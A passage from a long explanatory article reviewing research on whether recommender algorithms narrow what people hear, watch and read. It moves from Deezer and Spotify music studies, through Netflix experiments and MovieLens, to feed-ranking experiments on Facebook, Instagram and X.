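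The Deezer and Spotify studies measure different things, so they could both be right about recommendations even though their results seem to conflict. Suppose one person plays 100 very similar folk songs once each, and another plays one raga and one polka 50 times each. The folk listener has the highest possible dispersion (1.00), while the second listener's is very low (0.02). But the folk listener is also an extreme specialist by GS-score, with a score near 1, and the second listener is more of a generalist at 0.71. A recommender that keeps finding new songs similar to the old ones would therefore increase dispersion while keeping listening musically narrow.

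Villermet and colleagues chose not to use a musical map partly because many people have several separate tastes, and averaging them hides the differences. The average position of a listener who loves only metal and baroque music falls between the two, where there may be nothing they like. But the measures they used, dispersion and popularity, don't reflect how songs sound.

They also compared subscribers with 39 French radio stations. All four groups of subscribers repeated songs less than most stations did, though a station that broadcasts all day has far more chances to repeat songs than a person who plays about 16. In artist popularity, the groups ranked near the middle of the stations. The public station FIP gave 71% of its matched plays to artists in the least popular quarter, compared with 7% at the pop station NRJ. The comparison therefore depends at least as much on which human editor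 is the baseline as on whether humans or software choose the songs.

### Are countries listening to the same songs?

Spotify's national charts became less alike between January 2017 and June 2020, the opposite of what we would expect if recommendations spread global hits. Bello and Garcia (2021), in *Cultural Divergence in popular music*, followed the daily top 200 in 39 countries over that period. The number of different songs across all the charts grew, chart positions became more evenly divided among songs, and the songs became less similar in sound. The Rao–Stirling index of diversity, which combines these three measures, rose until 2020 and then leveled off.

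An average over pairs of countries can hide what happens to global hits, because very few songs are hits everywhere. Bello and Garcia therefore used zeta diversity, a measure from ecology, to calculate the average number of songs that the charts of two countries share, then three, and so on up to 20. Overlap fell at every group size. It fell slightly faster for larger groups, which suggests that global hits became rarer, but this extra decline was small compared with the general one.

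Charts became more alike within clusters of similar countries and less alike between clusters. Spain, for example, was grouped with Latin America rather than the rest of Europe. People in Madrid and Mexico City could therefore have more hits in common than before, even as diversity across the world increased.

Spotify's recommender is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Charts on iTunes, which sells downloads, diverged at about the same time, though Bello and Garcia warn that the two services may influence each other. They also cite a company estimate that algorithmic recommendations accounted for at most a fifth of Spotify's streams. They favor the explanation that cheaper production and distribution let more local musicians reach an audience, which gave people more chances to act on tastes they already had, but they didn't test this directly.

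Later data are more mixed. *The Sound of Diversity* (Cuntz, Muscarnera and Sahli, 2025) measured the share of domestic music in iTunes charts in 17 countries from 2013 to 2022. That share rose in Japan, Italy, Germany and South Africa, and fell in the United Kingdom, Brazil, Spain, Belgium, Australia and Mexico. In France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, it had risen but had recently begun to fall. A falling domestic share doesn't always mean convergence on American music. Spanish listeners, for example, may replace Spanish songs with Puerto Rican ones.

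*International Music Trade* (Cuntz, Muscarnera and Sahli, 2025) reports that American and British music still dominated Apple Music's global charts from 2017 to 2024, but the share of artists from Italy, Nigeria, Uruguay and several other countries rose. National tastes also remain distinct. *Do Music Preferences Reflect Cultural Values?* (2025) found that differences in musical preferences between countries followed broader cultural boundaries.

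All of these studies rely on charts, which show little about what individuals listen to. Every person in Italy could listen to fewer kinds of music while Italy's chart became more distinctive.

### Do recommenders favor foreign music?

In 2022, Lesota and others tested recommendation algorithms on data from Last.fm users. A neural network called NeuMF recommended less local music than people already played, while the older ItemKNN method recommended more in most countries. They measured this bias as the local share of a user's recommendations minus the local share of that user's listening, averaged over users. If 38% of a French user's plays are French and three of ten recommended songs are French, the bias for that user is 30 − 38 = −8 percentage points.

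Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, repeated the test with 30,000 Deezer users in France, Germany and Brazil. The biases differed from those on Last.fm. Their size and even their direction could change with the number of songs recommended, random variation in training, and whether the model was trained on data from one country or all of them. Anyone claiming that "the algorithm" favors foreign music therefore needs to specify the model and its settings.

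The results also depend on the dataset and on how "local" is defined. The most-played songs among French Last.fm users included old British tracks by Portishead and Radiohead, while French Deezer users mostly played recent hits, many of them French rap. In Brazil, the share of local music was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm. This gap is also a reason for caution about the feedback-loop simulations that used Last.fm data. Half of French users' labeled Deezer streams were local when artists were assigned to the country where they mainly worked, but only 34% were local when artists were assigned to their country of origin.

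The dispute is sharpest in Australia. Will Page, a former chief economist of Spotify, reported that the number of Australian artists among the country's 10,000 most streamed fell 30% between 2021 and 2024. He blamed algorithms that recognize language but ignore geography. *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* (Malik and Morrow, 2026) checked his claim with data from February 2025 on 2.27 million tracks and 5,000 Spotify playlists in seven English-speaking countries. It found no evidence that AI was "killing" Australian music. However, it found that AI playlists in every country closely resembled American ones and used a quarter as many different tracks as editors' playlists.

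Popularity bias could produce this pattern even if the software has no information about nationality. Established artists made 77% of the American tracks in the sample but only 22% of the Australian ones, so a system that favors established artists will also favor Americans.

This finding seems to conflict with the Deezer study, in which software chose less popular artists than editors did. The two studies covered different platforms and years, and Malik and Morrow measured what playlists contained, not what people played. Counting tracks can also understate the range of a personalized playlist. In Anderson and colleagues' test, the software chose 70 to 100 songs for each user from a pool of more than 400, so two people could open the same playlist and get different songs.

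Page's point about language fits many of the national trends. Japanese and Italian singers face little foreign competition in their own languages, and local music's share rose in both countries. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (Porcaro and Monaldi, 2025) also reports that local artists in Italy remained dominant as streaming grew. Australia, Britain, Spain, Mexico and Belgium share languages with other large music markets, and local music's share fell in all five. Brazil is an exception, since its local share fell despite its huge Portuguese-language industry. But the trends come from iTunes downloads, so language may affect local music's share through ordinary competition as much as through streaming algorithms.

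### Songs in 2025 and 2026

The podcast experiment, the GS-score study and the Deezer listener study all cover listening in 2019, and recommenders have changed since then. The newer evidence on music is mostly about playlists, charts and catalogues, which can't show whether individual listeners' habits are now narrower or broader than they otherwise would be.

*Playing to the Algorithm*, a paper presented in 2025, uses an economic model to estimate what would happen if Spotify recommended songs differently. With random recommendations, fewer songs would enter the market and listeners would be 4% worse off, but the songs would vary more in length. With recommendations based only on popularity, a few superstars would benefit and listeners would be 13% worse off. The paper concludes that recommenders have reduced the overall variety of music while bringing in more songs and making listeners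 better off. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about what people enjoy. They include the benefit of songs that people would grow to love after repeated plays only if the model allows tastes to change.

AI-generated music has made catalogue size a poor measure of what people hear. By July 2026, AI-generated tracks made up more than half of Deezer's new daily uploads, according to Europa Press' *La música generada con IA supera ya el 50%* (2026). RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) puts the number at 90,000 a day. At that rate, AI would add about 33 million tracks a year, compared with just over 50 million songs in Spotify's entire catalogue around 2020.

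Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that this flood of uploads has had little effect on what Deezer's users play. A count of available titles would therefore show an enormous increase in variety, while a measure based on plays would hardly change. Deezer planned to remove tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months.

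Deezer excludes AI music from its recommendations, so its figures can't show what a recommender that predicts engagement would do with such music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer had detected and excluded more than 42 million AI-generated tracks by October 2026, and planned to let users hide them from search results too. On a service without this rule, new AI tracks would start with no listening data, like the obscure song with ten showings, but their makers could upload thousands and need only a few to become popular.

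Some AI-generated music already reaches listeners in other ways. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music, while Deezer's internal data show that 57% of people have some. The figures come from different groups, since the survey covered 9,000 people in eight countries and the playlist data came from Deezer. If both figures described the same people, at least 31% would be wrong about their own playlists. One forgotten track among 500 is enough to count toward the 57%, so that figure doesn't show how often people listen to AI music.

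## Did better recommendations narrow what people watch?

The evidence for film and television is more recent and more direct than the evidence for music. From February to April 2025, Netflix withheld every improvement to its recommender from one group of subscribers and gave the improvements to another group as engineers released them. Aridor and colleagues compared the two groups, 8,559,252 subscribers in all, over 60 days. The improvements spread viewing over more titles and slightly increased how much people watched.

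### A frozen recommender and an improving one

Netflix periodically runs these "holdback" tests to measure the combined effect of many small changes. During this test, engineers adjusted the design and training of the ranking models, changed the weight of actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, added specialized rankers for parts of the app, and updated the data the models learn from. Engineers did not intend any of these changes to promote titles of a particular popularity, so any shift between hits and lesser-known titles was a side effect of pursuing engagement.

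| Outcome | Improved recommender compared with frozen one |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |

The fall in HHI means that the effective number of titles rose by about 6% for recommendations and by just over 1% for plays. Plays presumably changed less because people can ignore a suggestion, search for a hit they already had in mind or carry on with a series.

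Aridor and colleagues ranked titles by plays and called the top 5% "superstars", the bottom half the "long tail" and everything between them the "middle tail". Recommendations and plays both moved from the superstars to the middle tail, while the long tail barely changed. The biggest titles lost the most. Some economists had predicted that online platforms would instead help the hits and the obscure titles and hurt those in the middle.

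These effects are small, but they come from two months of routine engineering on a very large service. Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* (2025) reports over 95 billion hours of viewing, and 0.37% of that is about 350 million hours.

The average person also played more titles, but this doesn't mean that people's viewing became less alike. Total diversity is diversity within individuals times diversity between them. The effective number of titles across all subscribers rose by about 1.2%. If each person's effective number rose by the same percentage, subscribers would differ from one another about as much as before. This is a rough guess, because Aridor and colleagues report only the plain count of titles per person. Still, the experiment gives no clear sign of either filter bubbles or homogenization.

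The average title didn't suit people noticeably better. Subscribers with the improved recommender finished more titles, or watched at least 45 minutes of them on the first day (+1.3%), and gave more thumbs-up ratings (+0.57%). But the share of their titles that they watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that they gave a thumbs-up, while the ratio of positive to negative ratings hardly changed. One explanation is that the better recommender led people to try extra titles. People tend to like their tenth title less than their first, so a few more titles would lower the average even if the recommendations were good. Aridor and colleagues tried to correct for this but couldn't tell whether the titles suited people better or worse.

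### Why titles in the middle gained

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model of three titles: a superstar, a middle title and a niche title. Each viewer has one favorite. The recommender tries to identify that favorite and recommends the superstar whenever it fails.

In a hypothetical audience of 100 viewers, 50 prefer the superstar, 40 the middle title and 10 the niche title. An early recommender recognizes half of the middle title's fans and a tenth of the niche title's fans, and shows everyone else the superstar. As a result, 79 viewers see the superstar, 20 the middle title and 1 the niche title. Better software recognizes 60% of the middle title's fans and 20% of the niche title's fans, so 74 viewers see the superstar, 24 the middle title and 2 the niche title. Although the share of niche fans recognized doubled, the niche title gained only one viewer while the middle title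 gained four, because the niche title had so few fans.

Niche titles are also harder to match in the first place. In a more detailed version of the model, the recommender gives each title a score:

score = average appeal + w × taste signal

The taste signal is a noisy estimate of how much more a particular viewer would like the title than most people do. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and it depends on the precision of the signal, which is the amount of data on the title multiplied by the quality of the technology. If tastes have a variance of 1, then

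w = precision / (1 + precision)

In an example with invented numbers, the superstar has an average appeal of 2, the middle title 1 and the niche title 0. The middle title has 1 unit of data and the niche title 0.05. One viewer has a taste signal of 1.5 for the middle title, and another has a signal of 3 for the niche title. Neither viewer especially likes the superstar, so it scores its average of 2 for both.

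| Quality of technology | Middle title's score for its fan | Niche title's score for its fan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.50 × 1.5 = 1.75 | 0 + 0.048 × 3 = 0.14 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 2.13 | 0 + 0.130 × 3 = 0.39 |
| 100 | 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.49 | 0 + 0.833 × 3 = 2.50 |

At first, the system recommends the superstar title to both viewers. When the technology becomes three times as good, the first viewer gets the middle title, but the second still gets the superstar, despite having a stronger taste for the niche title. The second viewer gets the niche title only after a further, huge improvement. On this account, better recommendations help titles of middling popularity before they help niche ones, and Netflix's recommendations had reached the middle titles by 2025.

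In this model, data and technology multiply each other, so making the software three times as good helps a title as much as tripling its data. A small service with modern software could therefore default to recommending hits as often as a large service with old software. Aridor and colleagues expect their result to apply to music, books and social media where hits already reach their fans and moderately popular titles have enough data for the software to learn from. Many smaller services may not have that much data.

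The model fits the results well, but its assumptions nearly guarantee them. In the model, every mistake sends a viewer to the superstar, so any gain in accuracy has to move recommendations away from it. A real recommender can also make the opposite mistake and recommend an obscure documentary to someone who would rather see the hit. Correcting that mistake would make viewing more concentrated. The experiment could have found more concentrated viewing but didn't, so it is much better evidence than the model.

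### Going back to an older recommender

Two months is a short time for a recommender that has been in development for about two decades. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could improve its recommendations by 10%. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), the team that won in 2009 adapted matrix factorization, a kind of collaborative filtering that gives each viewer and film a short list of numbers.

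Early personalization already seemed to spread viewing. In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) measured this with "effective catalog size", which is much like the effective number of titles. They compared each member's highest-ranked videos with the same number of the most popular videos. At the rank from which people typically played something, the effective catalog size was about four times as large with personalization. They acknowledged that random suggestions might spread viewing even more. They also found that the main ranking algorithm worked better with "a pretty healthy dose" of popularity mixed in, so the preference for hits was partly deliberate.

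Zielnicki and colleagues modeled what about two million American users watched on Netflix over 35 days in early 2025 to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its current recommendation system. Each day, a user in the model picks one of about 7,000 titles or nothing. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits the user's viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The bonus varies with the title and its place on the page. The model can separate the bonus from the user's taste because Netflix makes some of its recommendations partly at random to learn from the response.

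| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | HHI of viewing | Gini of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

With the popularity list, the effective number of titles would be about 30% lower than now. With random titles, it would be less than 3% higher, but engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would fall. In this model, the current recommender reduces variety very little compared with random recommendations, and the hits are popular mostly because people want to see them.

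The popularity list would raise one measure of concentration, the HHI, much more than the other, the Gini coefficient. The HHI depends mainly on the biggest titles, whose combined share would grow a lot. The Gini reflects inequality across all 7,000 titles, most of which would have small audiences under any of the four systems. Someone who looked only at the Gini could conclude that showing everyone the same hits makes no difference to variety.

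Zielnicki and colleagues tested the model against an experiment on what viewers choose when a title becomes less prominent. For five weeks, Netflix gave eight groups of about a million users each more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the others. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with what people did, which is good evidence that it can predict the effects of modest changes to the page.

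Replacing the whole recommender is a much larger change, and the estimates for it are less certain. The model used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorization that Netflix had not used. It spread viewing over only about 4% more effective titles than the popularity list did, which fits poorly with the fourfold difference that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported. Part of the gap arises because the fourfold figure describes titles near the top of a ranking, while the model covers all viewing, including searches. But a well-tuned older system might also have done better, in which case the 37.5% overstates a decade's progress.

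The model's estimates of people's tastes also come from viewing that Netflix's recommender had already influenced. Someone who came to like Korean drama, or the hits Netflix promoted, through recommendations keeps that taste in the simulation with random titles, even though years of random suggestions might never have produced it. The simulation therefore shows what would happen soon after a switch but can't show how viewing would have developed without the recommender.

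The claim that recommendations account for 80% of viewing goes back to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who wrote in 2015 that Netflix's recommender "influences choice" for about 80% of hours, with search accounting for the rest. That 80% includes viewing by people who would have found the same show anyway. A study by Zielnicki and colleagues helps to interpret the figure. It compared people who saw a recommendation for a title with average users who didn't, and divided the difference in how likely they were to watch it into three parts. About 51% of the difference was because Netflix had picked people who already liked that kind of title. Another 7% was the boost that a recommendation gives a title with an average user. The remaining 42% was because the people Netflix picked responded more strongly to the recommendation than an average user would. This last effect was largest for moderately popular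 titles, in line with the experiment.

Kellogg Insight quotes Guy Aridor, who worked on both Netflix studies, as saying that recommenders of ten years ago may have had a "clustering problem" that today's system has largely overcome. That would explain why the Netflix results differ from some of the simulations in which recommenders concentrated demand, since many of those simulations used older algorithms. But this is only a partial explanation, because the results for Amazon and Last.fm also varied widely between algorithms and datasets.

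### Titles that resemble one another

Viewing on Netflix is spread thinly across many titles. The most popular title of early 2026, the film *War Machine*, had 147 million views, according to Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026). Even at two hours a view, that is only about 0.3% of the 97 billion hours people watched. A more serious worry is that these titles may be very similar to one another, which neither Netflix study measured.

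In a hypothetical market, a thriller and a comedy each get half the plays. The HHI is 0.5. Rao–Stirling diversity, which also accounts for how different the titles are, is 0.5 if the two have nothing in common. A recommender then spreads viewing evenly across the comedy and four thrillers that are 90% similar to one another, so each title gets 20% of plays. The HHI falls to 0.2, which means the effective number of titles rises from 2 to 5. But Rao–Stirling diversity falls to 0.37, because 80% of plays now go to thrillers that are nearly the same.

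Netflix's move from superstars to the middle tail could have been like this, or it could have brought people to documentaries and foreign comedies they would otherwise never have found. Zielnicki and colleagues could have checked, because their model learned from what people watch which titles are alike. It placed *Despicable Me 4* close to *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and far from the adult drama *A Man in Full*. They used these similarities to predict choices but calculated diversity from title shares alone.

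Researchers at GroupLens, a University of Minnesota lab, had measured similarity a decade earlier. The lab runs MovieLens, a free website that recommends films but doesn't show them. In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), the researchers used a large set of tags to calculate how similar each user's rated films were to one another over time. They dropped each user's first 15 ratings and those from the following three months, so that films people had seen before joining wouldn't distort the results (GroupLens, 2014). They then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. "Followers" had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and "ignorers" had never taken any.

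Both groups watched an increasingly narrow range of films, but the group that followed recommendations narrowed less. The recommendations also became narrower as people rated more films. This suggests that people narrow their viewing on their own and that a recommender can slow the process. However, nobody assigned the users to the two groups. People who take recommendations may be more curious, which could explain the whole difference.

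### Staying close to what is familiar

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, offer a reason why people would narrow their viewing even without recommendation software. Watching a film gives people information about similar films, which makes those films safer choices.

In their example, four films lie on a circle. A viewer who knows nothing about them expects each to be worth 0, with a variance of 1. She watches the first film, which turns out to be worth 0.5. She now expects each of its two neighbors to be worth 0.25, with a variance of 0.75, and the film on the far side to be worth 0.125, with a variance of 0.94. The neighbors look better and safer, so she picks one of them.

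Caution can keep her nearby even after a disappointment. If the first film is worth −0.5, she expects −0.25 from the neighbors and −0.125 from the distant film, so the distant one looks better. But a cautious viewer subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

value of a film = expected worth − ½ × caution × variance

With a caution of 2, the neighboring films are worth −0.25 − 0.75 = −1.00 to her and the distant film is worth −0.125 − 0.94 = −1.06, so if she watches anything, she watches another film like the one she disliked.

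In the model, this habit comes from a lack of information, so a recommender can break it by showing her that the distant film is good. Each person's viewing then becomes more varied. But the recommender's information covers only the part of a film's value that all viewers share, so everyone gets the same information and their viewing becomes more alike. A recommender that also predicts individual taste would send different people to different films, which might reduce this homogenization. The results from Netflix are compatible with that, although they don't test it.

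*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment on MovieLens that tested whether recommendations change what people believe about films. For each user, the website took the 750 unseen films it rated highest and divided them at random into three groups of 250. It could recommend films from the first group. It also asked users how much they expected to like films from the first and second groups, which drew attention to those films. It did neither for the third group. The main analysis covered 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

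People watched about 1.2% of the films in the third group. Drawing attention to a film raised that share by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending the film raised it by 1.8 points. Most of the recommendation's effect therefore came from something other than awareness of the film. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more confident and moved their expectations towards the website's prediction. Watching a film also made people more certain about similar films, as assumed in the circle model, but being recommended a film did not.

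The experiment didn't measure whether anyone's viewing became more or less varied. MovieLens doesn't host films, so the team inferred viewing from ratings and surveys. The experiment does show that a recommendation can overcome the uncertainty that keeps the cautious viewer near familiar films. Whether this broadens her viewing depends on which films the software picks. On Spotify, personalized podcast suggestions led more people to listen but narrowed the mix of categories among those who listened.

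### Sixty days and one catalog

Everyone who wrote up the Netflix experiment worked for the company during the project, and the finding that better software spreads viewing suits the company's interests. Random assignment makes the comparison trustworthy, but the researchers could still have chosen measures that made the company look good. The data are private, so outsiders can't calculate how similar the titles were.

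The experiment also can't measure effects that spread by conversation. If the improved recommender leads a million people to a show and they talk about it, subscribers with the frozen version hear about it too. Both groups then watch it, so comparing them doesn't reveal the effect. Aridor told Kellogg Insight that a medium-sized title very occasionally grows into a hit this way. *KPop Demon Hunters* grew by word of mouth after a small cinema release in June 2025, and Netflix counted another 130 million views of it in the first half of 2026. A recommender that is good at finding audiences for medium-sized titles might therefore also help create the next big hit, and a 60-day test could easily miss it.

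Engagement gains held steady or grew from week to week, so they weren't just a reaction to novelty. But two months may be too short for people's tastes to widen or go stale. If HHI kept falling by 1.2% every two months, it would take a little over four years to produce the entire difference that the simulation found between matrix factorization and the current system. Nobody knows whether the changes accumulate at that rate.

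Netflix also decides which titles are available. The recommender can spread viewing more evenly over the catalog, but it can't offer a film that the company never bought or commissioned. If Netflix replaced its silent films and Iranian dramas with crime series of middling popularity, the HHI might well fall again, even though viewers would have less variety to choose from.

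## Do engagement-ranked feeds narrow the news and opinions people see?

Unlike Netflix, which chooses its own catalog, a social network ranks whatever its users and publishers post. If people there see a narrow range of news and opinion, the cause could be whom they follow, what the software ranks first or what they stop to read. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried mainly about readers' own choices, warning that people who can filter their news may avoid topics and opinions they haven't chosen in advance. Ten years later, in describing the filter bubble, Pariser attributed the filtering to software. Both predict similar narrowing, but changing the ranking would help much more if Pariser is right about the cause.

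### Ten newspapers or two

The concern that engagement-ranked feeds narrow what people see combines three claims, and each needs its own measure. People may see fewer topics or sources, measured by the effective number of outlets in a feed (1/HHI). They may see fewer opposing views, which researchers usually measure as the share of "cross-cutting" posts, those from sources that lean towards the other political side. Or they may see a distorted sample of what others think. One measure of distortion is a view's share of the feed divided by its share of a reference set, such as all recent posts from the accounts a person follows.

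If a liberal reader's feed is split evenly among ten liberal newspapers, it has ten effective outlets and a cross-cutting share of zero. A feed split evenly between one liberal and one conservative paper has only two effective outlets, but its cross-cutting share is 50%. If both papers then print only their angriest columnists, neither figure changes, but the reader gets a less accurate idea of what most people on either side think.

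Bengani and colleagues cite an audit of Google News in Germany in which eleven outlets supplied 86% of the articles over six days. That is still more outlets than a household gets from a single newspaper subscription. They also cite survey research in which people who read news online came across more sources by accident than people who read it only offline.

Researchers use a segregation index to measure how separate conservative and liberal audiences are across a whole population. Suppose one news site has 80 conservative and 20 liberal visitors, and another has the reverse. The average conservative visits a site whose audience is 68% conservative (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%), while the average liberal visits one whose audience is 32% conservative. The index is the difference between these shares, 0.36. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports an index of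 about 0.35 for political news sites on Facebook around the 2020 US election, so the audiences there were about as separate as in this example.

### Who does the filtering?

A common reply to Pariser is that people's own choices narrow what they see more than algorithms do. The Facebook study that produced the 0.35 figure covered 208 million US adults and compared the people who could have seen each news story, those who did see it and those who clicked on or reacted to it. Segregation increased from each group to the next, and Iyer reports that both algorithms and users contributed. Stories from Pages and Groups, which people choose largely by ideology, had more segregated audiences than stories from friends.

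Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one gives a cleaner test of the ranking's effect, because both show posts from the same accounts. On Facebook in 2020, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what people saw with the usual ranking and 48.1% with a chronological feed. Sources with opposing politics supplied 20.7% and 18.7%, respectively. The ranking therefore showed people more from both sides and less from sources in the middle. In both feeds, like-minded sources supplied 72% of the content that came from sources with a clear leaning, so the ranking didn't change the balance between the two sides.

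Polarization alone is poor evidence about who did the filtering. Michaud and Jansson (2026), in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, describe two groups whose opinions respond to the messages they receive. In the simplest version of their equations, a small gap between the groups at first grows if

β × [(1 − τ)η + τ] > 1

Here β is how strongly people respond to messages, η is the extent to which each group hears only from its own members, and τ is the extent to which an intermediary, such as a chatbot, adapts messages to what the receiver already thinks. With β = 1.5, the gap grows as fast when η is 0.8 and τ is 0 as when η is 0 and τ is 0.8. It can also grow when both are zero, if people give enough extra weight to information that suits them. A platform's ranking and a person's choice of friends can both raise η, so even a correct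 estimate of η wouldn't settle the dispute between Sunstein and Pariser.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

For several years, the best evidence on the effects of changing a feed came from a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that people with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed group therefore spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than the usual feed group.

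On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content, 69% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% fewer uncivil posts than the ranked feed. But it didn't significantly change people's political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarization (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other one).

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the filter bubble hypothesis more directly. For three months, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower in the feeds of some of the 23,377 participants. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what these participants saw. Cross-cutting sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, but sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting gained more. The team found no measurable effect on eight attitudes,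 including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and could confidently rule out changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

Participants also partly undid the change, because they were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to react to any given cross-cutting post. This supports Sunstein's emphasis on readers' choices, as does the finding that only about a fifth of all US users got more than 75% of their content from like-minded sources. Politics and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, so there was little political content to rearrange.

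A third experiment removed reshared posts from participants' feeds. This cut the political news they saw by more than half and reduced their knowledge of the news, but it didn't significantly change their political attitudes.

Facebook's normal ranking may not protect people from untrustworthy sources as well as the 69% figure suggests. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. The chronological-feed study covered this period but didn't account for the changes.

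Facebook has also changed its ranking since then. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) describes a 2021 update that explicitly made political and civic news less visible, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that algorithm changes reduced the visibility of news over that period. A company can narrow the topics in a feed by policy, whatever its model predicts people will click. Findings also depend on whether researchers measure the share or the number of political posts. The 2026 study found that the share could change sharply while the number barely changed, as happens when ten political posts appear among 200 others instead of 100.

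### What people on X say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all of them. The engagement-ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side than the most recent tweets, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. Reading them made users feel worse about the other side. The study measured exposure and immediate feelings at one point in time, so it can't show whether the feelings lasted.

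Users liked tweets in the engagement-ranked feed slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, but they liked the engagement-ranked feed's political tweets less. The ranking was therefore showing them political tweets that they clicked on but said they didn't want.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty the user had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, including fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on what people say they want could therefore be calmer but contain fewer opposing views. The small pool limits this result, because users might have kept civil tweets from the other side if there had been more to choose from.

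### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can now change how a platform's posts are ranked without its permission. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X as they loaded. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

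In the summer of 2024, the experiment changed 1,256 people's feeds for seven days. Participants who saw 91% fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. Liking, resharing and time on X didn't change significantly.

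In this study, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking could therefore spread hostility just by favoring politics. This is in some tension with the audit by Milli and colleagues, in which the ranking also favored angrier political tweets over other political tweets.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigning 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from 95 outlets across the political spectrum.

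On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. The evidence on polarization is fairly weak, since the team tested ten main outcomes and this one only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction. Participants used Facebook and Reddit slightly less and X slightly more.

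Adding news to the feed is the closest test of whether a wider range of sources makes people better informed. The added news made up as much as 15% of the feed and reduced polarization, but it had no significant effect on news knowledge, and participants reported worse experiences on the platforms.

### Switching the algorithm on

Most feed experiments start with people who have used a ranked feed for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also included people who had been using X's chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks.

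| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative political posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal political posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The algorithm cut posts from news organizations by more than half. It also shifted the political mix to the right, making conservative posts 1.17 times as common as in the chronological feed and liberal posts only 1.03 times as common. Democrats saw a larger share of opposing views, as the conservative share of their political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 47 to 45 percentage points, so by this rough measure their feeds became slightly less segregated.

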